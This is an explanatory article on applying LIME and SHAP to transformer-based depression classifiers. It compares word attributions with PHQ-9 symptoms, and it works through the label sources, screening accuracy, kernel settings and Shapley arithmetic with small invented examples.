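# Explaining depression classifiers with LIME and SHAP, and checking the explanations against PHQ-9 symptoms

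## Depression classifiers, the PHQ-9 and three ways to check an explanation

A depression classifier is a program that takes something a person wrote or said and outputs a probability that the text belongs to a "depressed" class. Researchers build these programs from social media posts and interview transcripts, partly in the hope of reaching people who put off seeing a clinician. In *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection on Social Media*, Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan (2026) found that over 80% of the studies they surveyed used data from Reddit or X (formerly Twitter).

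Many of these classifiers are transformers, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, and they output a probability without an explanation. Researchers therefore apply a second method to the trained classifier, a practice called post-hoc explanation. Two such methods, LIME and SHAP, give each word in a text an attribution, a number for how much the word raised or lowered the output. Researchers then often compare the highest-scoring words with the nine symptoms in the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), a form doctors use to screen for depression, and take a good match as a sign that the classifier uses the right evidence. How strongly a match supports that conclusion depends on what the classifier computes, what its training labels recorded and what the PHQ-9 measures.

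### From a post to a probability

Many text classifiers start from BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018, or from related models such as RoBERTa and ALBERT. The researchers trained BERT by hiding words in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicted the hidden words well. This training was unrelated to mental health. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower task with a much smaller set of labelled examples.

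Software first splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. It adds a marker token at the front and replaces every token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT. Twelve layers then recalculate each vector using all the others in the text, so "down" has a different vector in "I feel down" than in "I sat down". The marker's final vector serves as a summary of the whole text.

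To turn this into a depression classifier, the researcher attaches one small layer that computes two weighted sums of the summary vector, a score z₁ for "depressed" and a score z₀ for "not depressed". The difference s = z₁ − z₀ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the text belongs to the depressed class. A standard formula converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Log-odds of 0 give a probability of 0.50, and log-odds of 1.5 give 0.82. Suppose the classifier gives a post a 0.82 probability of being "depressed". The training software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.20 if the post is labelled "depressed" and 1.70 if it is labelled "not depressed". The software then adjusts all the weights, including those in the twelve original layers, slightly to reduce the penalty, and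 goes on to the next few posts.

*Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same weighted sum and formula, logistic regression, as its example of a model people can understand. In that example, the inputs are quantities such as age or a test score, and a clinician can read each weight as an odds ratio. BERT's final layer does the same arithmetic on 768 numbers that nobody has named, and the way BERT computes those numbers from the text is opaque.

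The formula also flattens out near its ends. One extra unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98, so the same word can look important or trivial depending on whether a researcher measures its effect in log-odds or in probability. The probability also does not measure how ill anyone is. In *DECK*, Novikova and Shkaruta (2022) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on 23,454 tweets, on a smaller set of 546 tweets and on transcripts of 189 interviews, and used the output probability as a confidence score. A confidence of 0.95 means that the text resembles the training texts labelled "depressed" far more than the others. It does not indicate severity, because mild and severe cases carry the same label and the penalty contains no term for severity or symptoms.

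### What the labels record

Whatever fine-tuning adds about depression comes in through the labels, and researchers get these in several ways that do not measure the same thing.

One common source of depression labels is a person's own announcement of a diagnosis. Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017), in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, searched Reddit for phrases such as "I was just diagnosed with depression" and had three laypeople read each matching post to exclude hypotheticals, negations and quotations of other people. They kept the 9,210 users whom at least two readers accepted and matched them with 107,274 control users who posted in similar forums about as often. Because the controls had never used a term related to mental health, Yates and colleagues also deleted the diagnosed users' posts that contained depression terms, which would otherwise have given the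 label away (label leakage). They concede that they could not check whether the announced diagnoses were true, and that the depressed group omits people who never announce a diagnosis.

In the larger tweet collection that Novikova and Shkaruta used, one tweet announcing a diagnosis also gave the user's other tweets the "depressed" label. The two researchers kept those from the month before the announcement, so a remark about football from that month counts as a depressed text.

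Labelling by forum membership takes even less work, because every post in a depression forum goes into the positive class. The label therefore measures where somebody posts rather than whether they are depressed. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, list it with self-declared diagnosis among the proxies that have shown poor validity. In *Data set creation and empirical analysis for detecting signs of depression* (2022), all the posts came from forums about mental illness, yet the two domain experts who labelled them still needed a "not depressed" category in their guidelines, for example for people asking about a medication or seeking help for a friend.

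When annotators label a text by reading it, the labels reflect what they infer from the words, so much depends on who the annotators are. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a large collection of video diaries that college students labelled from the content and titles. The labelling in *ReDSM5* (2025) was more careful. A licensed psychologist went through 1,484 Reddit posts, marked the sentences that supported or contradicted each of the nine depression symptoms in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and wrote a short reason for each decision. Sentences or words that a person marks as evidence for a label are called rationales.

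Even symptom-level labels can be wrong. *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (2024) questions the validity of PRIMATE, a set of Reddit posts with PHQ-9 symptom labels, and provides new labels for one symptom, anhedonia (the loss of interest or pleasure). The new labels distinguish posts that only mention the symptom from posts that give enough information to answer the questionnaire item, and they record whether the symptom is the writer's own.

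Interview datasets usually take their labels from a questionnaire in which participants rate their own symptoms. The dominant example is DAIC-WOZ, in which a hidden human operated an on-screen interviewer. Its labels come from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) cites a systematic review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates for language-based detection came from the DAIC-WOZ family of datasets.

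Depression classifiers rarely learn from clinicians' diagnoses. *Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment* (2025) presents a new dataset with expert-verified diagnoses and names two earlier datasets with clinical diagnoses. One had 53 participants, including 24 patients, and the other had 78, including 26 patients.

This limits what any explanation can show. If the label records forum membership, even a perfect explanation of the classifier describes only how people in that forum write.

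### The PHQ-9

Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set out to give primary care doctors one short form that patients could complete alone. The patient marks how often, over the last two weeks, each of nine problems has bothered them:

1. little interest or pleasure in doing things
2. feeling down, depressed or hopeless
3. sleeping badly or too much
4. tiredness or low energy
5. poor appetite or overeating
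6. feeling bad about oneself, or like a failure
7. trouble concentrating
8. moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless
9. thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm

Each answer scores 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. Kroenke and colleagues chose these round numbers partly because clinicians would remember them.

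The PHQ-9 items follow the symptoms in the diagnostic manual. Under DSM-5, major depression requires at least five of the nine symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, along with significant distress or impairment. The Beck Depression Inventory, another self-report form common in this research, has 21 items and covers some things the PHQ-9 omits, such as self-dislike and loss of interest in sex.

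The usual cut-off for a positive screen is a total of 10 or more. Kroenke and colleagues tested it on 580 patients, whom a mental health professional interviewed by telephone without knowing their scores. The cut-off identified 88% of people with major depression (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 88% of people without it (its specificity). In *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021) pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies. Sensitivity and specificity were both 85% in studies where trained clinicians had conducted semistructured interviews. Sensitivity fell to 64% against fully structured interviews, which need no clinical judgement. Negeri and colleagues attribute the gap to the fully structured interviews, which produce many false diagnoses.

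These percentages make a positive screen seem more reliable than it is, because most people in a waiting room are not depressed. In the 2001 sample, 103 patients scored 10 or more. Interviewers diagnosed major depression in 36 of them, a milder depressive disorder in 34 and no depressive disorder in 33. Negeri and colleagues calculate that the chance of major depression after a positive screen rises from 23% to 65% as the disorder's prevalence increases from 5% to 25%.

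So a score of 10 is a reason to assess the patient further. Kroenke and colleagues' rule for diagnosis counts symptoms instead of using the total score. It requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest, and suicidal thoughts count if present at all. A patient who marks "several days" for six items and "more than half the days" for two reaches 10 with only two symptoms at the required frequency. Even when a patient meets the rule, the clinician has to exclude physical causes, ordinary bereavement and a history of mania.

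Kohrt, Gurung and colleagues (2025), in *Is there a mental health diagnostic crisis in primary care?*, compare the PHQ-9 to a thermometer, which registers a fever without identifying the disease. Generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress, anaemia and an underactive thyroid can all raise the score. They cite pooled data in which 24% of people scored 10 or more, while clinical interviews put the prevalence of depression at 12%. Shani and Stade note that the PHQ-9 has low specificity in psychiatric clinics because it was designed for primary care.

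A classifier's training labels are least reliable for people who score near the PHQ-9 cut-off. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, estimate that a person's score must change by about six points to exceed measurement error with 95% confidence. A researcher who splits a dataset at 10 puts participants who score 9 and 11 in opposite classes, although the same person could produce both scores without any real change. The cut-off that performs best also varies between samples. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, cite a review of 172 accuracy studies of depression questionnaires in which 76% found a "best" cut-off other than the standard one. The median study had about 20 depressed participants.

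### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation of a classifier's output can be good in more than one sense, and much confusion in this literature comes from testing whether an explanation is good in one sense and then claiming it is good in another.

Faithfulness is how well the explanation describes what the classifier responds to, so the evidence for it has to come from the classifier. For example, a researcher can mask a high-scoring word (delete it or replace it with a neutral token) and check whether the predicted probability drops.

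Plausibility is how well the explanation matches the reasons people think should count. The evidence comes from people, typically from the overlap between the high-scoring words and an annotator's rationale, rather than from the classifier's inner workings.

Whether a clinician can use the explanation is a separate question. It depends partly on clinical grounding, which means tying outputs or explanations to recognised symptoms such as the PHQ-9 items. Grounding puts the explanation in terms clinicians use, but it may still tell them nothing new. Joyce and colleagues want a model to present its inputs and outputs in line with how clinicians reason, which in diagnosis largely means asking which condition best accounts for the evidence. Among the studies they reviewed, eight applied explainable AI to brain imaging or EEG, and only three of those evaluated, even partly, how people might use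 the explanations. Evaluation was more common in studies of survey data.

The three checks can give different results, as in this invented post: "Can't sleep again, and I've lost all interest in the band. My therapist moved our session to Tuesday." A classifier gives the post a 0.91 probability of depression. When a researcher masks "therapist", the probability falls to 0.38. Masking "can't sleep" leaves it at 0.90, and masking "lost all interest" leaves it at 0.89.

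An explanation that gives "therapist" by far the highest score is faithful but implausible, because an annotator looking for signs of depression would mark the sleeplessness and the lost interest. The clinician learns from it only that the writer already has a therapist.

Suppose an explanation highlights "can't sleep" and "lost all interest". It is plausible because the annotator agrees with it, and it looks clinically grounded because the phrases correspond to items 3 and 1 of the PHQ-9. But it is wrong about the classifier, which relies on mentions of a therapist. A clinician who believed the explanation would expect the program to flag the next person who describes insomnia and lost interest, and if that person has no therapist to mention, the program may well miss them.

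Suppose finally that a better classifier does respond to the two symptom phrases and the explanation highlights them, so that it is both faithful and plausible. The clinician still does not know whether the sleeplessness occurred on two nights or twelve, which is what the PHQ-9 item measures, or whether grief or a thyroid problem caused it. The post is also only two sentences long, so anyone who read it would have noticed both phrases without the highlights. The highlights would be far more useful if they picked those two sentences out of a long history, such as those in the Reddit dataset that Yates and colleagues built, where the average user had written 969 posts.

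## How LIME assigns weights to the words of a post

To score the words of one post, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes thousands of copies of the post with words deleted at random and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple formula, called the surrogate model, that predicts the classifier's probabilities from the words that remain. The formula's coefficients are the word scores. LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any text classifier, including BERT.

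*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with an example of label leakage. A classifier separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

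### From deleted words to scores

For a post with d distinct words, LIME works as follows:

1. Pick a random number s between 1 and d, and delete s randomly chosen words from the post. Repeat this n times to get n copies.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of "depressed".
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the fewer words the copy has lost.
4. Fit a linear formula to the recorded probabilities, counting copies with large weights more heavily.
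5. Report the coefficients of the few words that matter most.

Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a single minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the post, f is the classifier and g is a candidate surrogate. Ω(g) keeps the explanation short. For text, it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. L measures how badly g imitates f:

L = Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))², with g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

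The i-th copy is xᵢ, and zᵢ lists its words, with 1 for each word still present and 0 for each deleted one. The coefficient β₁ is then the score of the first word, β₂ the score of the second, and so on. The weight πᵢ comes from a formula called a kernel:

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²)

Dᵢ is the distance between the copy and the original post, and ν is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. (Ribeiro and colleagues write σ² in place of 2ν².) For text, LIME uses the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, show that it reduces to a function of the share of words deleted:

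Dᵢ = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

At the software's default width, ν = 0.25, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. Every value of s is equally likely, so the average copy has lost about half its words. LIME's "local" sample therefore includes many texts that no person would have written, and the scores partly reflect how the classifier handles broken sentences.

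### What the software does by default

Finding the best K words exactly is too slow, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients by least squares. The documentation of the LIME software describes a different default. It selects words by adding them one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and by the size of their coefficients otherwise. It then fits a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients. The other defaults also affect the scores:

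| Setting | Default | Effect on a post |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 5,000 | The classifier runs 5,000 times for one explanation |
| Kernel width | 25 (ν = 0.25, because the code multiplies distances by 100) | Copies missing half their words still count substantially |
| Words reported | 10 | The explanation omits all other words |
| Word boundaries | Any character that is not a letter, digit or underscore | "can't" becomes "can" and "t" |
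| Repeated words | Deleted together | Every "I" in the post shares one score |
| Random seed | Not fixed | The scores change from run to run |

LIME's default treatment of repeated words suits classifiers that ignore word order. According to the documentation, users should switch it off when the classifier uses word order, as BERT does. LIME then scores each occurrence separately and replaces each deleted word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The ferret library, which applies LIME to transformers, scores each position separately by default and uses the model's mask token as the placeholder.

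The Interpreto library makes only 100 copies by default, removes each word with probability 0.5, and fits the surrogate to the classifier's raw scores instead of its probabilities. Unlike probabilities, raw scores do not level off when the classifier is confident, so this choice alone can change a word's weight.

Two studies that both report "LIME scores" may therefore have computed different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. For LIME, the main one is which altered copies count as the post's neighbourhood. The paper proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

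### A post with three words

Suppose a post reads "Can't sleep, worthless", and the user has set the software to treat "can't" as one word. Removing words from this three-word post can produce eight different copies, including the full post and the empty one. For each copy, the table gives an invented classifier probability, the value from an unweighted linear fit to all eight, and the weight that LIME's default kernel would assign.

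| Words kept | Classifier's probability | Unweighted linear fit | LIME's kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.0375 | 0.0003 |
| can't | 0.15 | 0.2250 | 0.24 |
| sleep | 0.10 | 0.1750 | 0.24 |
| worthless | 0.50 | 0.4250 | 0.24 |
| can't, sleep | 0.45 | 0.3625 | 0.76 |
| can't, worthless | 0.55 | 0.6125 | 0.76 |
| sleep, worthless | 0.50 | 0.5625 | 0.76 |
| can't, sleep, worthless | 0.80 | 0.7500 | 1 |

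Because each combination appears exactly once, the unweighted coefficient of a word is the average probability of the four copies that contain it minus the average of the four that do not. For "can't" this is 0.4875 − 0.3000 = 0.1875. The same calculation gives 0.1375 for "sleep" and 0.3875 for "worthless". The intercept β₀ is 0.0375.

The three scores and the intercept add up to 0.75, while the classifier's probability for the full post is 0.80. They differ because a least-squares model fits all eight values as closely as possible overall and may not match any of them exactly, including the one being explained. SHAP avoids this gap because Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline.

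The fit also does not capture the combined effect of the words in "can't sleep". Adding "can't" to an empty post raises the probability by 0.05, and adding "sleep" does not raise it. Adding both raises it by 0.35, so most of the effect comes from the combination. The linear formula has no term for a combination, so it divides the effect between the two words, and "sleep" gets a positive score although it does nothing by itself. Someone who concludes from that score that the classifier treats "sleep" as a sign of depression would wrongly expect it to react to "I sleep well".

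Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful when the classifier is strongly non-linear near the post, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. The software returns R² as this estimate, which is the share of variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In this example, R² is 0.91, but a surrogate with a fit this high can still miss the one interaction that a clinician would care about.

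A surrogate with an extra term for the pair "can't sleep" does much better. Refitted to the eight copies, it has coefficients of 0.05 for "can't", 0 for "sleep", 0.275 for the pair and 0.3875 for "worthless", and its prediction for the full post becomes 0.82. ELI5, another library with a LIME explainer, includes pairs of neighbouring words in its surrogate. That would help with "can't sleep" but not with "can't seem to get any sleep", where the two words are far apart.

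### How kernel width changes the scores

LIME's result for this post would differ from an unweighted fit. LIME deletes one, two or three words equally often, so a third of its copies are empty, and the software includes the intact post only once. The default kernel then gives almost no weight to the empty copies. The table below shows the scores for the same classifier and post under several weightings, without the ridge penalty.

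| Weighting | can't | sleep | worthless | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight copies equal | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| LIME's sampling, very wide kernel | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| LIME's sampling, default kernel | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| LIME's sampling, very narrow kernel | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The score of "can't" is twice as high with the very narrow kernel as with the very wide one. With a narrow kernel, the copies that get substantial weight are missing only one word, so "sleep" is still there when "can't" is deleted, and the deletion breaks up the phrase. With a wide kernel, "sleep" is often already missing, and deleting "can't" changes little. A very narrow kernel therefore measures the effect of removing one word from an otherwise complete post, while a wider one measures the word's average effect in texts with many gaps.

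Changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in one document was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

One experiment on numerical data suggests that narrowing the kernel may help. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) generated data with eight features using rules they had written, so they knew which three features mattered for each case. For several cases, LIME mostly selected features that mattered across the whole dataset instead. When they made LIME sample ten times closer to one such case, it selected the correct three.

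*OptiLIME* (2020) treats kernel width as a trade-off, because wider kernels give more repeatable scores but a poorer fit to the classifier near the post being explained. For the three-word post, a width of 0.05 would leave the 5,000 copies with a combined weight of about 3. The ridge penalty, which is negligible at the default width, would then be strong enough to pull all the scores towards zero.

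In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute much of LIME's instability on images to this mechanism. They calculate that, with 20 image regions and a narrow kernel, a copy with half of the regions removed gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty then dominates the fit, and the scores stabilize very slowly as the number of copies grows. With the default text kernel, a copy of a post with half of its words removed has a weight of 0.50, so this explanation applies to posts only if a researcher narrows the kernel.

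### Why repeated runs differ

LIME can rank the words of a post differently each time it runs, even with the same settings, because it draws new random copies of the post. This has little effect on a three-word post, since 5,000 draws cover its few possible copies hundreds of times over. But a post with 30 distinct words has more than a billion possible copies, and each run draws a different set of at most 5,000, so small differences between scores depend on chance. The ten-word cut-off makes this more visible, because a word ranked tenth in one run can drop out of the explanation in the next.

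Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, on the grounds that distant copies get low weights. Later work contradicts this. *Green LIME* (2025) counts over 1,000 articles that name LIME in their title, abstract or keywords, and identifies instability as the most frequent criticism. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that only three features appeared consistently across 100 runs of LIME on the prediction for one patient in a breast cancer dataset.

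LIME's explanations of text can be more stable than that. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each of two newsgroup messages, using a classifier with 92% accuracy. For one message, LIME selected the same three relevant words in every run. For the other, it mostly selected uninformative words. They count this as uncertainty in LIME, but LIME could equally be correct that the classifier relied on uninformative words in that message. Repeating LIME can show whether its output is stable, but not which of these interpretations is right.

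Burger, Chen and Le (2023) ran the most relevant test in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*. They explained predictions from fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT models using between 1,000 and 7,000 copies, and compared each explanation with the one for the same text and classifier at the default 5,000. On average, the explanations were 84% similar for a dataset of symptom descriptions and 71.5% similar for film reviews, which are longer. For the reviews, small changes in the number of copies made a large difference below about 4,000. Each comparison changed both the number of copies and the random draw, so the figures do not separate their effects. The lower similarity for longer texts is still a concern for depression research, where a forum post or an interview transcript can be long.

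Using more copies reduces the variation, but each one requires another run of the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction from a simple text model with 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes for a large image network. *BayLIME* (2020) concludes that the only effective way to speed LIME up is to query the classifier less often, which makes the explanations less consistent. Researchers with a slow classifier therefore have a reason to use fewer copies and accept less consistent explanations.

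Fixing the random seed makes the output identical without making it more accurate, since it repeats one arbitrary draw. Running LIME with several different seeds and reporting how much each score varies is more informative. This need not take many runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds that its estimates of LIME's stability change little with the number of runs, although five runs gave a slightly distorted result on one dataset.

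Published explanations of depression classifiers do not always include such a check. In *Interpretability of Fine-grained Classification of Sadness and Depression*, Singha Roy, Basu and colleagues (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa to separate sad sentences from depressed ones, and applied LIME to example sentences. For "I feel so emotional today", LIME gave "today" and "i" heavy weights towards "sad". These weights might come from a quirk of the training data, from the effect of a longer phrase being split between its words, or from chance in one random draw. Singha Roy and colleagues show only one explanation for the sentence, which is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

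### What the mathematics proves

Mardaoui and Garreau examined whether LIME gives sensible scores when the right answer is known. In their main theorem, they prove that for classifiers with bounded outputs, such as probabilities, LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. These values depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings, and they give an exact formula for them.

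The theorem guarantees this only for enormous samples. The number of copies it requires grows with d⁹ × e^(10/ν²), and at the default kernel width the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. In practice, far fewer copies suffice. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on Yelp reviews with a few dozen distinct words, and the scores clustered around the predicted values at the default 5,000 copies but varied widely at 50.

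Several properties follow from the formula:

- The scores are additive across models. If a researcher averages the probabilities of two classifiers, the limiting LIME scores for the combined classifier are the averages of the two sets of scores.
- With a wide kernel and a long text, a word's score depends on the classifier's average output over copies that keep the word, compared with the same average for a typical word. A score is therefore relative to the rest of the post.
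- For simple rules based on the presence of words, LIME gives large scores to the words in the rule and small ones to the others. One test rule returned 1 if a review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything".
- For a linear model, each score is approximately 1.36 times the model's own coefficient for the word, multiplied by the word's TF-IDF value. TF-IDF is a measure that is high for words that are frequent in one text and rare in others.

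These results are reassuring about LIME on models that people could already understand. They apply to classifiers that represent a text as TF-IDF values, which discard word order, and they don't account for LIME's selection of the top words. Mardaoui and Garreau also could not prove that a word the classifier doesn't use gets a score of exactly zero.

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) extended the analysis to a small network with one attention layer, the component a transformer uses to combine information from different words. They found that LIME's score for a word is approximately the word's contribution to the output minus the contribution of the placeholder that replaces it. If the two contributions are equal, the score is near zero no matter how much attention the word receives. The scores therefore depend on the choice of placeholder,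 and an odd string such as "UNKWORDZ" may itself affect the output.

The formula holds for long texts and assumes that no token repeats, although it also matched LIME's output well on real reviews with repeated words. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up over several layers. BERT has twelve layers and further non-linear steps that their network omits, so the faithfulness of LIME's scores for a fine-tuned depression classifier has to be tested on that classifier, for example by deleting the words LIME scores highest and checking how the prediction changes.

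## How SHAP divides a prediction among words

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also scores words by running the classifier on altered copies of a post, but its scores must add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full text and for an empty one. For the invented post "Can't sleep, worthless", those outputs were probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, so the scores of the three words add up to 0.70.

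SHAP divides a prediction among words using a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a payoff among players who earn it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to classifiers by treating the parts of the input as players and the output as the payoff.

### Adding the words in every order

Start with an empty post and put the words back one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change in probability when it arrives. That change depends on which words are already there, so a word's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. Three words can arrive in six orders:

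| Order of arrival | Credit to "can't" | Credit to "sleep" | Credit to "worthless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| can't, sleep, worthless | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| can't, worthless, sleep | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| sleep, can't, worthless | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| sleep, worthless, can't | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| worthless, can't, sleep | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| worthless, sleep, can't | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.383 |

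Every row adds up to 0.70 because the steps always lead from the empty post to the full one, so the averages also add up to 0.70.

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For word i in a post of n words:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S stands for any set of the other words, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of words in it. f(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before word i. For "can't", S can be empty, "sleep", "worthless" or both, which gives

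1/3 × 0.05 + 1/6 × 0.35 + 1/6 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.183

The unweighted linear fit in the LIME example uses the same four gains but gives each a weight of one quarter, so its scores are close to the Shapley values. They add up to 0.7125 because least squares does not require them to add up to 0.70. With LIME's default kernel, the scores add up to about 0.75.

### Three properties and one solution

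Lundberg and Lee considered every explanation that consists of a starting value plus one number for each word present, a class that includes LIME. They wanted three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the word scores add up to the classifier's output for the post.
- Missingness: a word that is absent from the post gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's score does not fall.

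"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the word scores and a baseline value add up to the classifier's output. Missingness means that an absent word scores zero, and consistency means that a word's score can't fall if the model changes so that the word contributes more. LIME's kernel and penalty are chosen by rule of thumb, so its scores can violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The theorem doesn't specify what the classifier should receive in place of a missing word, and that decision can matter more than the choice between LIME and SHAP.

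### Kernel SHAP

A post with n words has 2ⁿ possible copies, since each word is either present or absent. At a thousand copies a second, a classifier would take about 12 days to score every copy of a 30-word post and over 36 million years for a 60-word post. Published SHAP scores for transformers are therefore nearly always estimates.

Lundberg and Lee's own approximation, Kernel SHAP, borrows LIME's method of fitting a weighted linear formula to some of the copies. They proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit has no penalty, covers all the copies, and gives a copy with k of the n words this weight:

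π(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. For the empty post and the full post, the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. In practice, the software forces the formula to match the classifier exactly on those two copies, so the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for them.

In the three-word example, the six copies other than the empty and full posts each have a weight of 1/3. A least-squares fit to those six, constrained to give 0.10 for the empty post and 0.80 for the full one, gives the same values as before, 0.183, 0.133 and 0.383.

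For longer posts, the copies that keep very few or nearly all of their words get the most weight. With 30 words, a copy with one word left and a copy missing one word both weigh 0.033, while a copy with 15 words weighs less than a billionth. LIME's kernel favours only copies that have lost few words, but Kernel SHAP relies just as much on the response to a single word, which looks even less like the classifier's training data.

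SHAP's documentation says the software runs 2n + 2,048 copies by default for a post of n words, or 2,108 for a 30-word post. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) describes a much smaller number, 2n + 1, as common practice, which would be 61 copies for the same post. The copies are a random sample, so the scores can vary between runs, as LIME's do.

Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP has also kept only ten features by default. In a 30-word post, at least 20 words get a score of zero, and the scores of the others add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline. A word with a score of zero may still have affected the prediction but ranked below the top ten.

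### Grouping neighbouring words

If researchers don't choose a method, the SHAP software explains a transformer classifier with a different approximation, the Partition explainer. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (2023) describes this explainer as widely used for interpreting language models.

The Partition explainer arranges the tokens in a tree, joining neighbouring tokens into short phrases and phrases into longer stretches, up to the whole post. It divides the output among the largest branches, then each branch's share among the smaller branches inside it, and so on down the tree. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) traces them to a 1977 paper by the game theorist Guillermo Owen.

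An Owen value averages only over the orders in which the members of a group arrive together. If "can't" and "sleep" form a group, the two orders with "worthless" between them drop out of the table above. The remaining four give 0.1875 for "can't", 0.1375 for "sleep" and 0.375 for "worthless". If "sleep" and "worthless" form the group instead, the values are 0.175, 0.1375 and 0.3875. Both sets add up to 0.70. The choice of tree affects the scores, though only slightly here.

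According to SHAP's documentation, grouping tokens in a balanced tree makes the number of classifier runs grow with the square of the number of tokens, so 30 tokens need about a thousand runs instead of a billion. The total for a group also does not depend on how the classifier scores copies that contain only part of it. For example, the share of the phrase "can't sleep" comes only from copies that contain both words or neither.

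The method is popular but was poorly documented for years. *ShapBPT* (2026), which applies the same approximation to images, gives the full formula because it appeared to be missing from the published literature.

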